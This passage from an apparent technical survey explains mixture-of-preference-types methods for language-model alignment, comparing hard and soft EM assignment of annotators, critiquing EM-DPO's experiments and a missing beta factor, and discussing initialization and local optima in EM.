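Park and colleagues proved a bound on how much reward annotators lose, on average, by receiving their cluster's policy instead of the best policy for them personally. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that shrink as the whole dataset grows, the bound behaves like

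$$\Big(\frac{dK}{m}+D^2\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons per annotator and $D$ measures how much annotators differ from the rest of their clusters. To compute $D$, take the reward function whose average log-likelihood differs most between an annotator's own choices and the cluster's pooled choices, and average that difference over annotators. A larger K makes clusters more uniform, which lowers $D$, but also raises the first term because there are more weights to estimate. That term depends on comparisons per person, so recruiting more annotators doesn't reduce it. Because of the fourth root, halving its contribution to the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons from each annotator.

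The bound doesn't require the population to consist of K distinct types, since $D$ absorbs any differences within clusters. It does rest on several other assumptions:

- The shared features can express every annotator's true reward.
- The data determine those features uniquely, up to a rotation.
- There are enough comparisons for the features' sample covariances to lie within 10% of their true values.
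- The comparisons cover the kinds of responses that any candidate policy might produce.
- Annotators' individual weights vary in every one of the $d$ feature directions.

The last assumption fits a population of varied individuals better than one with a few distinct types. If there were only two types, there would be only two distinct sets of weights, which could vary in at most two directions. The assumption would then fail for features with more than two dimensions. The bound also applies to the best possible clustering, but an algorithm that alternates between assigning annotators and retraining models may stop at a worse one.

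In the same work, Park and colleagues also ran an experiment with real people. They used the five most prolific annotators from a dataset of judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and sorted them into two clusters. With Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the clustered reward models predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single model did. This is evidence that the five annotators differed in consistent ways. It is little evidence about whether the two clusters correspond to groups in a wider population, because the experiment had so few people and no record of their true types.

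### How many comparisons make the two methods agree

Thousands of comparisons per person also hide any difference between hard and soft assignment. To see when the difference matters, suppose every comparison offers a long response A and a short response B. Half of the annotators belong to type 1, which chooses A with probability 0.7, and half to type 2, which chooses A with probability 0.3. Every choice of A raises the log-odds that the annotator is of type 1 by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, and every choice of B lowers them by the same amount. For a member of type 1, the expected gain per comparison is

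$$0.7\times0.85-0.3\times0.85\approx0.34.$$

After five comparisons, the expected log-odds are 1.7, or about 84% certainty. After 20, they are 6.8, or 99.9% certainty. An annotator at that level counts almost entirely toward one type under either method.

However, some annotators make atypical choices, and hard assignment then puts them in the wrong cluster at full weight. The table shows the results of hard assignment in this example for a very large number of annotators, with ties broken at random.

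| Comparisons per annotator | Annotators in the right cluster | Estimated probabilities of choosing A (true values 0.70 and 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.71 and 0.29 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.70 and 0.30 |

If each annotator makes only one comparison, everyone who chose A goes to one cluster and everyone who chose B to the other. Each cluster then agrees perfectly, so the retrained models estimate probabilities of 1 and 0. With a neural reward model, the gap between the two rewards would keep growing for as long as training continued. With five comparisons per annotator, each type's estimated reward gap between A and B is still about 27% too large. With 20, the estimates are almost exact, even though 3% of annotators remain in the wrong cluster.

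Soft assignment doesn't push the estimates to extremes as hard assignment does. If it starts from the true values of 0.7 and 0.3, it stays there even with one comparison per annotator. But it would also stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because one choice per person is only enough to estimate the overall share of choices for A, which is half in both cases.

### Why hard assignment exaggerates differences

Hard assignment maximizes a different quantity from the mixture likelihood. Celeux and Govaert (1992), in *A classification EM algorithm for clustering and two stochastic versions*, defined the general method, known as classification EM. It includes k-means, the familiar algorithm that assigns each data point to the nearest of K centers and then moves each center to the average of its points. The quantity it maximizes is the classification likelihood, which treats the assignments $z_i$ as further unknowns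 to choose along with the models. Its logarithm is

$$\ell_{\text{class}}=\sum_i\log\big(\eta_{z_i}\,p_{i z_i}\big)=\ell+\sum_i\log\gamma_{i z_i},$$

where $\ell$ is the log of the mixture likelihood. The second equality follows from the definition of the responsibility.

The extra term is zero when every assignment is certain and negative otherwise, so hard assignment favors models that make annotators easy to classify, even if those models fit the data no better. In the example with one comparison per annotator, the pairs (0.7, 0.3) and (1, 0) have the same mixture likelihood because both predict that half of all choices are for A. The extra term is $\log 0.7\approx-0.36$ per annotator for the true pair, (0.7, 0.3), and zero for (1, 0), so hard assignment favors (1, 0). Celeux (2018) notes in *EM Methods for Finite Mixtures* that this bias grows as the types overlap more. More comparisons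 per annotator reduce it by making the types easier to tell apart.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1997), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, saw the same effect in numerical data. They drew 10,000 points from two overlapping bell curves centered at −2 and 2, and started hard assignment from the true values. Within eight iterations, it had moved the centers out to −2.13 and 2.13 and narrowed both curves. Each cluster had lost the tail that fell on the other's side and gained the other's tail.

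### What the missing mixture weights do

Kearns and colleagues also found a bias specific to hard assignment without mixture weights. They showed that the expected loss of this method equals a constant, plus a measure of how badly each model fits its own cluster, minus the entropy of the cluster sizes. Entropy is highest when all clusters are the same size, so the algorithm can lower its loss by splitting the data evenly, even if the models then fit worse.

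Hard assignment of annotators to types can create types where none exist. Kearns and colleagues fit two models to points drawn from a single bell curve, starting one model in the right place and the other far away. Unweighted hard assignment moved the second model toward the data and split the points into two nearly equal halves. With mixture weights, one model kept almost all the data and the other got only a few extreme points.

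The same can happen with annotators. Suppose everyone is indifferent between long and short responses and makes five choices at random. Unweighted hard assignment can produce one cluster of people who happened to choose the long response more often and another of those who chose the short one more often, with estimates of 0.69 and 0.31. These are close to the true values in the earlier example with two real types. More comparisons from the same annotators would reveal the mistake, because their new choices would split evenly in both clusters.

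Adding mixture weights removes the pull toward equal clusters, but with few comparisons it can merge types that are actually distinct. In the earlier example with two real types and five comparisons each, the weighted objective is slightly higher for one merged type than for two separate ones. With ten comparisons, it is higher for two.

The weights matter most when one type is rare. If type 2 makes up only 10% of the population, with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and five comparisons per annotator, the unweighted rule assigns 23% of annotators to type 2 even when both models are exactly right. Almost two thirds of those annotators belong to type 1. The weighted rule assigns 8% of annotators to type 2, about a third of them wrongly, but it finds only 53% of the minority, compared with 84% for the unweighted rule. A developer who cares most about finding minority members might accept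 the unweighted rule's extra errors, but a minority model retrained on its cluster would learn largely from untypical choices by majority annotators. With 20 comparisons per annotator, the choice of rule matters much less, because the evidence from a typical annotator far outweighs the difference in group sizes.

### The case for hard assignment

Hard assignment is easy to add to an existing training system because, once each annotator is assigned to a type, each reward model trains with the standard loss on unweighted comparisons. It also takes less computation. Soft assignment gives every comparison some weight in all K models, so a full retraining step processes the data K times, whereas hard assignment processes it once. Both methods must still score every comparison with all K models before each new assignment.

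Classification EM also tends to converge quickly. Celeux recommends it when the types are well separated, or as a way to find a starting point for ordinary EM, although it is sensitive to its own starting point. When a developer has dozens of comparisons from each annotator and the types differ clearly, the bias is small and the method saves computation. It is much harder to justify for datasets in which most annotators contribute only a few comparisons.

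Stochastic EM, a third option that Celeux also describes, keeps most of the computational savings without the systematic exaggeration. It assigns each annotator to a single type at random, using the responsibilities as probabilities, and draws again in every round. An annotator with responsibilities of 0.80 and 0.20 would be assigned to type 1 in about four rounds out of five, rather than in every round. Each comparison still trains only one model per round. The estimates fluctuate approximately around the maximum-likelihood answer, so the user has to average them over rounds or finish with a few rounds of ordinary EM. The randomness also helps the algorithm escape poor solutions. For large neural networks, averaging over many rounds of retraining could use up much of the computation saved.

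## K policies trained on weighted comparisons: EM-DPO, 2024 to 2026

EM-DPO, introduced by Chidambaram and colleagues, trains K policies, one per annotator type, without reward models. It uses the policies to estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, and it keeps these fractional responsibilities, which hard assignment discards. The trained policies can answer prompts immediately, whereas getting policies from K reward models would still take a round of reinforcement learning.

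### Computing responsibilities from policies

The algorithm keeps the two assumptions behind the mixture likelihood: each annotator has one of finitely many types, and prompts don't depend on type, so that a prompt $x$ has the same probability $\rho(x)$ for everyone. With the prompts included, and with $P_k$ for the choice probability of type $k$, the responsibility is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j\rho(x_{ij})\prod_j P_k(y^w_{ij}\succ y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{\sum_l\eta_l\prod_j\rho(x_{ij})\prod_j P_l(y^w_{ij}\succ y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(y^w_{ij}\succ y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{\sum_l\eta_l\prod_j P_l(y^w_{ij}\succ y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}.$$

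The product of the $\rho$ terms appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The developer therefore doesn't need to model what people ask about.

The cancellation fails when prompts carry information about types. Suppose two types are equally common, and 60% of type 1's prompts concern programming, compared with 20% of type 2's. A single programming prompt should raise the probability of type 1 from 50% to 75% before the annotator chooses a response, but EM-DPO would leave it at 50%. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if developers match prompts to annotators' skills.

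The choice probabilities come from the policies' implicit rewards, $s_k(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_k(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. As in ordinary DPO, these leave out a constant, $\beta\log Z_k(x)$, which now differs from type to type. That might seem to rule out comparing types, but the constant cancels inside each type's own choice probability, before the E-step compares one type with another:

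$$P_k(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(s_k(x,y_w)-s_k(x,y_l)\big).$$

For example, take one comparison, two types with equal mixture weights and $\beta=0.1$. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the individual tokens, or pieces of words. Suppose the three models give these totals:

| Model | Log-probability of the preferred response | Log-probability of the rejected response |
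|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Policy for type 1 | −38 | −43 |
| Policy for type 2 | −43 | −39 |

Relative to the reference model, type 1's policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The difference in implicit reward is $0.1\times(4+3)=0.7$, so type 1 would make this choice with probability 0.67. Type 2's policy has lowered the preferred response by 1 and raised the rejected one by 1, which gives a difference of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45. The responsibility of type 1 is therefore $0.67/(0.67+0.45)\approx0.60$. The E-step only scores responses already in the dataset, so the policies don't have to generate any text.

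The implicit reward can match a type's true reward exactly only if the policy can represent that reward function, and a real network may not be able to. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix it* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026) studies this case. Among the implicit rewards the policy can express, DPO fits the one whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. In EM-DPO, the responsibilities change each pair's weight, so two policies can have different errors even on questions where their types agree.

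### The M-step as weighted DPO

The mixture weights update as before, and the policies minimize

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k,\qquad \mathcal{L}_k=-\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log\sigma\big(s_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij})-s_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big).$$

Each $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the ordinary DPO loss with every comparison weighted by its annotator's responsibility. A developer with working DPO code needs to add only one number per annotator and type.

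The whole algorithm is then:

1. Make K copies of the reference model and set every mixture weight to $1/K$.
2. Score every comparison with all K policies and compute each annotator's responsibilities.
3. Set each mixture weight to the average responsibility of its type.
4. Train each policy with the weighted DPO loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the policies and the responsibilities.

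If the K policies start as identical copies, they give identical probabilities, so the first E-step would assign every annotator equally to all K types. Something else has to make the policies differ, such as an initial K-means clustering of the annotators.

The gradient of the weighted loss shows how step 4 treats a single comparison. Leaving out the prompt and the indices of the comparison, one comparison by annotator $i$ changes the policy for type $k$ in the direction

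$$\gamma_{ik}\;\beta\;\sigma\big(s_k(y_l)-s_k(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_k(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_k(y_l)\big].$$

Apart from $\gamma_{ik}$, this is the ordinary DPO update. The factor $\sigma(s_k(y_l)-s_k(y_w))$ is the probability of the opposite choice under policy $k$. In the earlier example of an annotator with responsibilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the third choice had probability 0.4 under type 1 and 0.7 under type 2. Leaving out $\beta$, its coefficient is $0.80\times0.6=0.48$ for type 1 and $0.20\times0.3=0.06$ for type 2. The ratio is eight to one, twice that of the responsibilities, because the opposite choice was twice as probable under type 1's policy.

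Whether the M-step splits into K separate training runs depends on which parameters the policies share. If each policy has its own parameters $\theta_k$, changing one policy affects only its own term in the sum, so the developer can minimize each term separately. The K runs can take place on different machines or one after another, and they exchange information only at the next E-step. The same is true if each policy is a separate adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to one frozen language model. If the policies share trainable weights, those weights receive gradients from every type, and the developer has to train all K policies together. Chidambaram and colleagues allow both arrangements.

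Sharing could help a rare type, which has too little data even with soft assignment. Every policy is trained on every comparison, but if $n$ annotators make $m$ comparisons each, the comparisons used to train type $k$'s policy have a total weight of only $nm\eta_k$.

### A factor of beta in the E-step

The October 2025 text of the paper gives two different formulas for the choice probability. The appendix derivation includes $\beta$, as above, but the algorithm in the main text omits it and uses the log ratio $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the implicit reward.

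The two formulas agree at $\beta=1$. The paper's language-model experiments used $\beta=0.1$, so omitting $\beta$ multiplies the log-odds of every choice by ten. In the example with the three models, the log-odds change from 0.7 to 7 for type 1 and from −0.2 to −2 for type 2. The probabilities change from 0.67 to 0.999 and from 0.45 to 0.12, and the responsibility of type 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.89. After three comparisons with the same scores, the responsibility of type 1 would be 0.77 with $\beta$ and 0.998 without it.

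The effect is larger once the policies fit the data well. For the two equally common types that choose a long response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, policies trained with $\beta=0.1$ fit these rates when their log ratios for the two responses differ by about 8.5. Multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives the correct log-odds of 0.85. Without $\beta$, the E-step computes the probabilities of choosing the long response as 0.9998 and 0.0002. If an annotator chose the long response three times out of five, the correct responsibility of type 1 is 0.70, but the formula without $\beta$ gives 0.9998.

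That is effectively hard assignment, and it would again exaggerate the differences between types. The mixture weights would also have little effect. If type 1 were nine times as common as type 2, this would add only 2.2 to the log-odds for type 1, about a quarter of what a single choice contributes.

If both steps omitted $\beta$, they would still use the same probabilities, so EM's guarantee would hold. The M-step would then be DPO with $\beta=1$, which would keep the policies closer to the reference model. The guarantee fails when the two steps use different values of $\beta$, because the responsibilities no longer make the lower bound equal to the likelihood that the M-step is meant to increase. An implementation of EM-DPO can avoid this by using the same $\beta$ in both steps, as the appendix does.

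### From three possible responses to a language model

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, tested EM-DPO only on a contextual bandit, a simplified decision problem in which a policy sees a short list of numbers and picks one of three responses. It didn't train any language models. Three groups of simulated annotators each had a different favorite response, with a reward so much higher than the other responses' rewards that they almost always chose it when they could. EM-DPO converged to the true group shares of 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%, while ordinary DPO served only the largest group.

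This showed that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold and the types are easy to separate. With ten comparisons each, almost every annotator would have revealed their favorite several times. Chidambaram and colleagues wrote at the time that they did not yet know how their approach would perform with language models.

Chidambaram and colleagues posted a thorough revision in October 2025. It was published in May 2026 at AISTATS, a statistics and machine-learning conference, with *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences* added to the title. The new subtitle refers to a theoretical analysis of choices among three responses. The revised algorithm accepts one preferred response and any number of rejected ones, using the Plackett-Luce probability that the preferred response is chosen first. The earlier version combined the K policies into a fixed blend that limits the worst-served group's loss.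 The revision can instead train a single new policy for that purpose, as an optional later step.

| | Bandit experiment, May 2024 | Opinion-poll experiment, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Three-layer network | Mistral 7B v0.3, a language model with about 7 billion parameters |
| Simulated groups | 3 | 4 |
| Comparisons per annotator | 10 | 32 |
| $\beta$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rounds of EM | Up to 100 | 5 |

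### Simulated annotators from four countries

The main language-model test in the revision uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on topics such as politics, religion and economics, with the distribution of answers in each country. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). For each comparison, they drew the preferred answer from the distribution for the annotator's country and picked the rejected answer at random from the others. For instance, 84% of Mexican respondents supported using the army to fight drug traffickers, 13% opposed it, and 3% refused to answer or didn't know, so a simulated Mexican annotator prefers "support" with probability 0.84.

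The training set had 1,500 annotators and the test set had 400, and each annotator had 32 different questions. That makes 48,000 training comparisons, of which about 7,200 came from the smallest group, Britain. Every question had eleven wordings, the original and ten rephrasings by GPT-4. The researchers used eight for training and kept three for validation and testing. The test therefore measures whether a policy recognizes a training question in new words, not whether it can predict a country's opinion on a new question.

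This procedure closely matches the mixture model's assumptions. Given the country, an annotator's answers are independent of one another, so the countries are the true types. The choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model. If a country gives answers $a$ and $b$ with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, and the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of the others, then $a$ wins a comparison between the two with probability $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward of $\log p$.

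One small departure is that the pair of answers in a comparison depends on the annotator's country, because the annotator picks the winner before the procedure adds a loser. On the question about the army, a Mexican annotator produces a comparison between "oppose" and "refuse" 8% of the time. In a country where answers split 40%, 40% and 20%, the same pair would appear 30% of the time. That pair is therefore evidence that the annotator isn't from Mexico, whichever answer won, but the E-step doesn't use this evidence.

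Real respondents are harder to sort into types than simulated ones. Mexicans who oppose using the army may share other views that most Mexicans don't, which would create groups within the country. The simulation draws each answer separately, which removes any such groups.

The researchers compared EM-DPO with three alternatives:

- Plain DPO trained a single policy on everyone's comparisons.
- DPO with true labels trained a policy for each country on the comparisons of that country's annotators.
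- K-means plus DPO first grouped the annotators by the text of their preferred answers, and then trained a policy on each cluster. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers with the language model RoBERTa-Large and averaged them for each annotator.

The K-means method was a weak baseline. It used two clusters for four countries, while EM-DPO had four policies. It also did not use the rejected answers, and because each annotator answered a random selection of questions, an annotator's average may reflect the questions they received as much as their views. EM-DPO's better result is therefore little evidence for EM in particular. K-means with four clusters, or hard assignment with the same four policies, would have been a more informative comparison.

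Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for EM-DPO by testing different values of K on validation data from each country. Accuracy showed no trend as K changed. For every country, the reward margin either peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it. The data did come from four countries, but the same test also gave four for a second dataset with three simulated personalities. As with the voting blocs, the fitted K isn't a reliable count of the groups that exist.

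### Higher margins, similar accuracy

The study reports the average reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. It also reports accuracy, the share of comparisons with a positive margin. EM-DPO had clearly higher margins than plain DPO, and its margins were higher even than those of DPO with true labels. Its mean accuracy was only slightly higher than plain DPO's, at about 0.735 compared with 0.730.

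Margins can show a real failure to serve a minority. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked them while training two smaller language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, with plain DPO on conflicting preferences. The margins for majority preferences rose, while those for minority preferences were negative and kept falling. A method that made the minority's margins positive would have corrected the direction training pushed the policy.

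A larger positive margin is not necessarily an improvement, because a policy can increase its average margin by becoming overconfident. In the Mexican example, "support" should beat "oppose" 87% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.87. A policy with exactly this difference has an average margin of 1.37, because the margin is negative in the 13% of comparisons that "oppose" wins. Doubling the difference doubles the average margin to 2.73 and leaves the accuracy at 87%. But the policy now predicts that "support" wins 98% of the time, and its average loss rises from 0.39 to 0.52. The log-likelihood of held-out comparisons would reveal this overconfidence, because exaggerated probabilities lower it.

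The simulated annotators answer at random according to their country's distribution, so even a perfect model would get only 87% of the comparisons between "support" and "oppose" right. On questions where a country is nearly evenly split, it could do little better than guessing. A small gain in accuracy might therefore be a large part of the possible improvement. The four countries may also agree on the more popular answer to many questions, and a single policy would then rank those answers correctly for all four. A perfect model's accuracy for each country is easy to calculate from the survey data and would show how much improvement was possible.

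The scoring rule also favors EM-DPO. For each country, the researchers evaluated all four policies on that country's data and reported the best score, whereas plain DPO has only one policy to evaluate. Even if all the policies were equally good, the best of four scores would tend to be higher than a single score by chance. The settings list 256 evaluation examples, which gives an accuracy near 0.73 a standard error of about 0.028. If the four scores had independent errors, picking the best would add about 0.029 on average. The real advantage is smaller because the four policies are tested on the same comparisons and make many of the same mistakes, but even a fifth of that amount would account for the whole difference of 0.005.

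Picking the best policy on the evaluation data also skips the step where a developer would have to choose a policy for a new user. That user doesn't arrive with a country label and a large set of comparisons for testing every policy. A fairer test would compute responsibilities from some of a test annotator's 32 comparisons, use them to choose a policy, and measure its performance on the rest. Each misidentified annotator would then lower the score.

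Both measures describe how a policy has changed from the reference model, not what it is likely to write. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward accuracy, the measure used here, from ranking accuracy, which is how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to write answer A as answer B, and training for a group that prefers B reduces this to 5 times. With $\beta=0.1$, B has a positive margin of 0.14, so the comparison counts as correct even though the policy is still five times as likely to write A as B.

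Such cases are common. Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained models they tested had ranking accuracies below 60% on widely used preference datasets, and that DPO rarely corrected the reference model's wrong rankings. In theory, DPO should correct them easily, since with $\beta=0.1$ even the 69% preference in the earlier example multiplies the reference model's odds by thousands. Actual training falls far short of this, so a group's policy could have good reward accuracy and still mostly give the answers that the reference model favored. A direct test would be to have each policy answer the survey questions and compare its answers with the country's distribution.

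The advantage over true labels is the most surprising result. The simulated annotators differ only by country and chance, so the advantage can't have come from EM finding more meaningful groups than the countries.

There are three other possible explanations. First, soft assignment lets a policy learn from people in other countries who gave similar answers, which could help Britain most because it has the least data. This would be a real benefit and should also improve held-out likelihood. Second, EM-DPO may have trained for longer. Its settings specify one pass through the data and five rounds of EM, so if each round continued from the previous policies, they made five passes in total, and longer training tends to widen margins. Third, an E-step without $\beta$ could have widened margins by assigning each annotator almost entirely to one cluster, producing clusters whose members agreed more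 than members of the real groups do. Giving every method the same number of training steps and reporting held-out likelihood would separate the benefit of shared data from the other two explanations.

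## Starting points and local optima

EM never lowers the likelihood, but its final answer depends on where it starts. The simplest start for a mixture of policies is K copies of one language model with equal mixture weights, and exact EM can't find any types from there.

### Why identical copies stay identical

If the policies start out identical and the mixture weights are equal, the E-step gives every annotator a responsibility of $1/K$ for each type. The M-step then trains each policy on all the comparisons, each with weight $1/K$. This constant factor doesn't change which policy minimizes the loss, so every policy becomes the one plain DPO would learn from the pooled data. The policies are still identical, so the next E-step returns $1/K$ again and further iterations change nothing. Unequal mixture weights don't help, because each annotator's responsibilities then equal the weights.

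This failure is easy to miss. The log-likelihood rises in the first round, since the pooled DPO policy fits the data better than the reference model does, and then levels off as it would in a successful run.

The pseudocode of EM-DPO starts this way, as does that of *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models to rankings of responses. In practice, Chidambaram and colleagues break the tie with an initial K-means assignment.

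Li and colleagues give each type its own LoRA adapter, which probably acts as a tie-breaker, although they don't name one. The adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Usually one matrix starts with random numbers and the other with zeros, so the product is zero. The K policies therefore begin as identical functions, and the first responsibilities are all $1/K$. But the gradient of the zero matrix depends on the random one, so the policies differ slightly after a single training step. Full copies of a model have no such random part, so they can only become different through noise in training, such as a different order of batches for each policy.

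### How fast a small difference grows

Take again two equally common types that choose the longer response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and suppose that the current estimates are $0.5+\varepsilon$ and $0.5-\varepsilon$. If an annotator chose the longer response $d$ more times than the shorter one, the log-odds of type 1 are about $4\varepsilon d$, and its responsibility is about $\tfrac12+\varepsilon d$. Refitting the models with these responsibilities gives

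$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{m}=\varepsilon\,\big(1+0.16\,(m-1)\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons per annotator and $0.16=(0.7-0.3)^2$.

With two or more comparisons per annotator, the factor is above 1, so any small difference grows, while with only one the factor is exactly 1 and the difference doesn't change. The difference grows much faster when each annotator makes more comparisons. If EM starts from 0.501 and 0.499, five rounds reach only 0.512 and 0.488 with five comparisons per annotator, but come within 0.01 of the true values with 20.

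EM-DPO's language-model experiment used five rounds and 32 comparisons per annotator, which would be enough to break a tie between the policies in this example. A developer with five comparisons per annotator could easily stop training while the policies are still almost the same. A real run is likely to be even slower because its M-steps are only partial.

### Merged types and early lock-in

Even a run that separates the policies can go wrong. The mildest problem is that the types are numbered arbitrarily, which is harmless unless someone compares or averages several runs without first matching up the types.

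Merged types are a more serious problem. One policy may fit two real types while two other policies split a third. A type can also become empty. Its responsibilities are proportional to its mixture weight, so a type with a tiny weight gets almost no training signal, and a type with zero weight never recovers. The Dirichlet prior described earlier keeps the weight above zero, but it doesn't give the policy anything distinctive to learn.

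Lock-in happens when the responsibilities get close to 0 or 1 before the models are accurate. Suppose annotators differ in two independent ways. Half choose the longer response with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. Half choose the more formal response with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. Each annotator makes 20 comparisons between responses that differ only in length and 20 between responses that differ only in formality. The best fit with two types separates annotators by length, because they differ more on length than on formality.

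Suppose instead that the starting point separates people by formality, perhaps because it came from clustering the text of their preferred answers. The two models estimate 0.7 and 0.3 for formality. Both estimate 0.5 for length, since each cluster contains equal numbers of people who like long and short responses. This is a fixed point of EM, but a small difference in the length estimates might grow and move EM away from it.

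If the models didn't differ on formality, such a length difference would grow by a factor of $1+0.36\times19=7.84$ per round. But a typical annotator's formality choices already make their type 99.9% certain, so a little evidence about length hardly changes their responsibility $\gamma$. Accounting for this multiplies the growth factor by the average of $4\gamma(1-\gamma)$ over annotators, which is 1 for an annotator whose responsibility is 0.5 and close to zero for one whose type seems certain. Here the average is 0.09, which lowers the growth factor to 0.72. The length difference therefore shrinks by 28% per round, and EM stays with the formality split, although its log-likelihood is about 2.1 per annotator lower than that of the length split.

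With 10 comparisons of each sort instead of 20, the factor would be $4.24\times0.27\approx1.14$, and EM would slowly escape. Extra comparisons therefore help EM break a tie but can also keep it stuck in a poor split. Omitting $\beta$ from the E-step, as the main text of the EM-DPO paper does, makes EM more likely to get stuck.

### What theory guarantees

The positive results on EM's convergence assume a good starting point. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (*Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, 2014) gave conditions under which each round of EM shrinks the distance to the best parameters by at least a constant factor, if EM starts close enough to them. With a finite sample, a fairly small number of rounds from such a start will, with high probability, give an estimate about as accurate as the maximum-likelihood one. They proved similar results for a version that takes one gradient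 step per round, which is closer to how developers train neural networks.

They worked out the details for three problems, two of which are mixtures. One has two equally common bell curves with known spread, centered at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The other has two equally common linear regressions with coefficients $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The symmetric trap is visible in their update for the bell curves,

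$$\theta_{\text{new}}=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[w_\theta(Y)\,Y\big],$$

where $w_\theta(Y)$ is the responsibility of the first curve for data point $Y$. At $\theta=0$ every responsibility is one half, so the update returns the overall mean of the data, which is zero, and EM never moves.

A Bradley-Terry mixture whose rewards are linear in known features is a mixture of logistic regressions. These two results don't cover it, because each outcome is a win or a loss, which carries less information than the numerical outcome of a linear regression. They are even further from covering neural rewards. Balakrishnan and colleagues do support the general strategy of finding a rough solution by another method and then refining it with EM, but their theorems don't establish how rough the first solution can be for a language model.

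A random start offers much less assurance of a good solution. Nathan Srebro had conjectured that every local maximum is global in a case that should be easy, with infinite data and equally common, well-separated Gaussians of known spread. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved that this is false for three or more Gaussians, and that a local maximum can be arbitrarily worse than the best solution.

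Their counterexample has two true centers close together and a third far away. The bad solution puts one estimated center between the close pair and the other two at the distant center. Moving one of those two to the close pair would fix this, but the likelihood falls along the way. With annotators, the equivalent would be one policy that serves two similar types, while two nearly identical policies split the members of a third, very different type.

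Jin and colleagues also showed that such failures are typical. If EM starts from M randomly chosen data points as centers, it can fail with probability at least $1-e^{-cM}$ for some constant $c$, so the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with M. To see roughly why, suppose a good start needs one point from each of M equally common groups. The chance of such a draw is $M!/M^M$, or 22% for three groups, 9% for four and 0.04% for ten. For a 95% chance of at least one such draw, a developer would need 12 starts with three groups, 31 with four and more than 8,000 with ten. These figures overstate the starts needed when the groups lie close together, because EM can then move a misplaced center.

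EM looks much safer with two curves. For centers at −4 and 4, a plot of the likelihood shows only the two correct solutions, which differ only in how the curves are numbered, and a saddle point where both estimates are zero. Jin and colleagues proved that the gradient version of EM almost surely avoids saddle points of this sort from a random start. This suggests that success with two types, as in the MaxMin-RLHF clustering test, is weak evidence that the same method will work with four or ten.

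### The convergence theorem for Mix-DPO

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, offer a convergence theorem for language-model policies. Their variant of mixture DPO gives each comparison its own hidden type, but the argument would be the same for annotators. They assume that

- the objective, which is the lower bound from the E-step, is smooth and finite;
- it falls to minus infinity as the parameters grow without limit;
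- the training steps shrink at a suitable rate;
- the gradient estimates are correct on average and not too noisy.

They conclude that the gradient tends to zero and that the parameters converge to a stationary point.

A vanishing gradient doesn't guarantee a useful solution. If all K policies equal the pooled DPO policy, the gradient for each type is $1/K$ times the gradient of the pooled loss, which is zero. A run that learned nothing beyond plain DPO would therefore be consistent with the theorem, as would the formality split, a solution with merged types, or a saddle point.

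The second assumption also fails for ordinary language models. Adding the same vector to every row of the output layer shifts all the next-token scores by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged, so the parameters can grow without limit while the objective stays the same. The KL penalty depends only on the policy's probabilities, so it can't prevent this growth, although Bohne and colleagues argue that it does. A penalty on the size of the weights would prevent it. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many steps, whereas in their experiments they trained for one to three passes through the data.

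In the test with three types, the mixture weights started at 1/3, and the reported average responsibilities ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The policies separated somewhat, with positive-sentiment scores ranging from 0.62 to 0.72. But average responsibilities this close to 1/3 are a reason to check, on held-out comparisons, how much better the mixture predicts choices than a single policy does.

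### A spectral start for ranking mixtures

The language-model experiments with EM-DPO, Mix-DPO and MoPLEx didn't compare different kinds of starting point. The best evidence on the question comes from *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, which describes a start for ordinary rankings in four steps:

1. Turn each ranking into a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every pair of items that records which of the two ranked higher.
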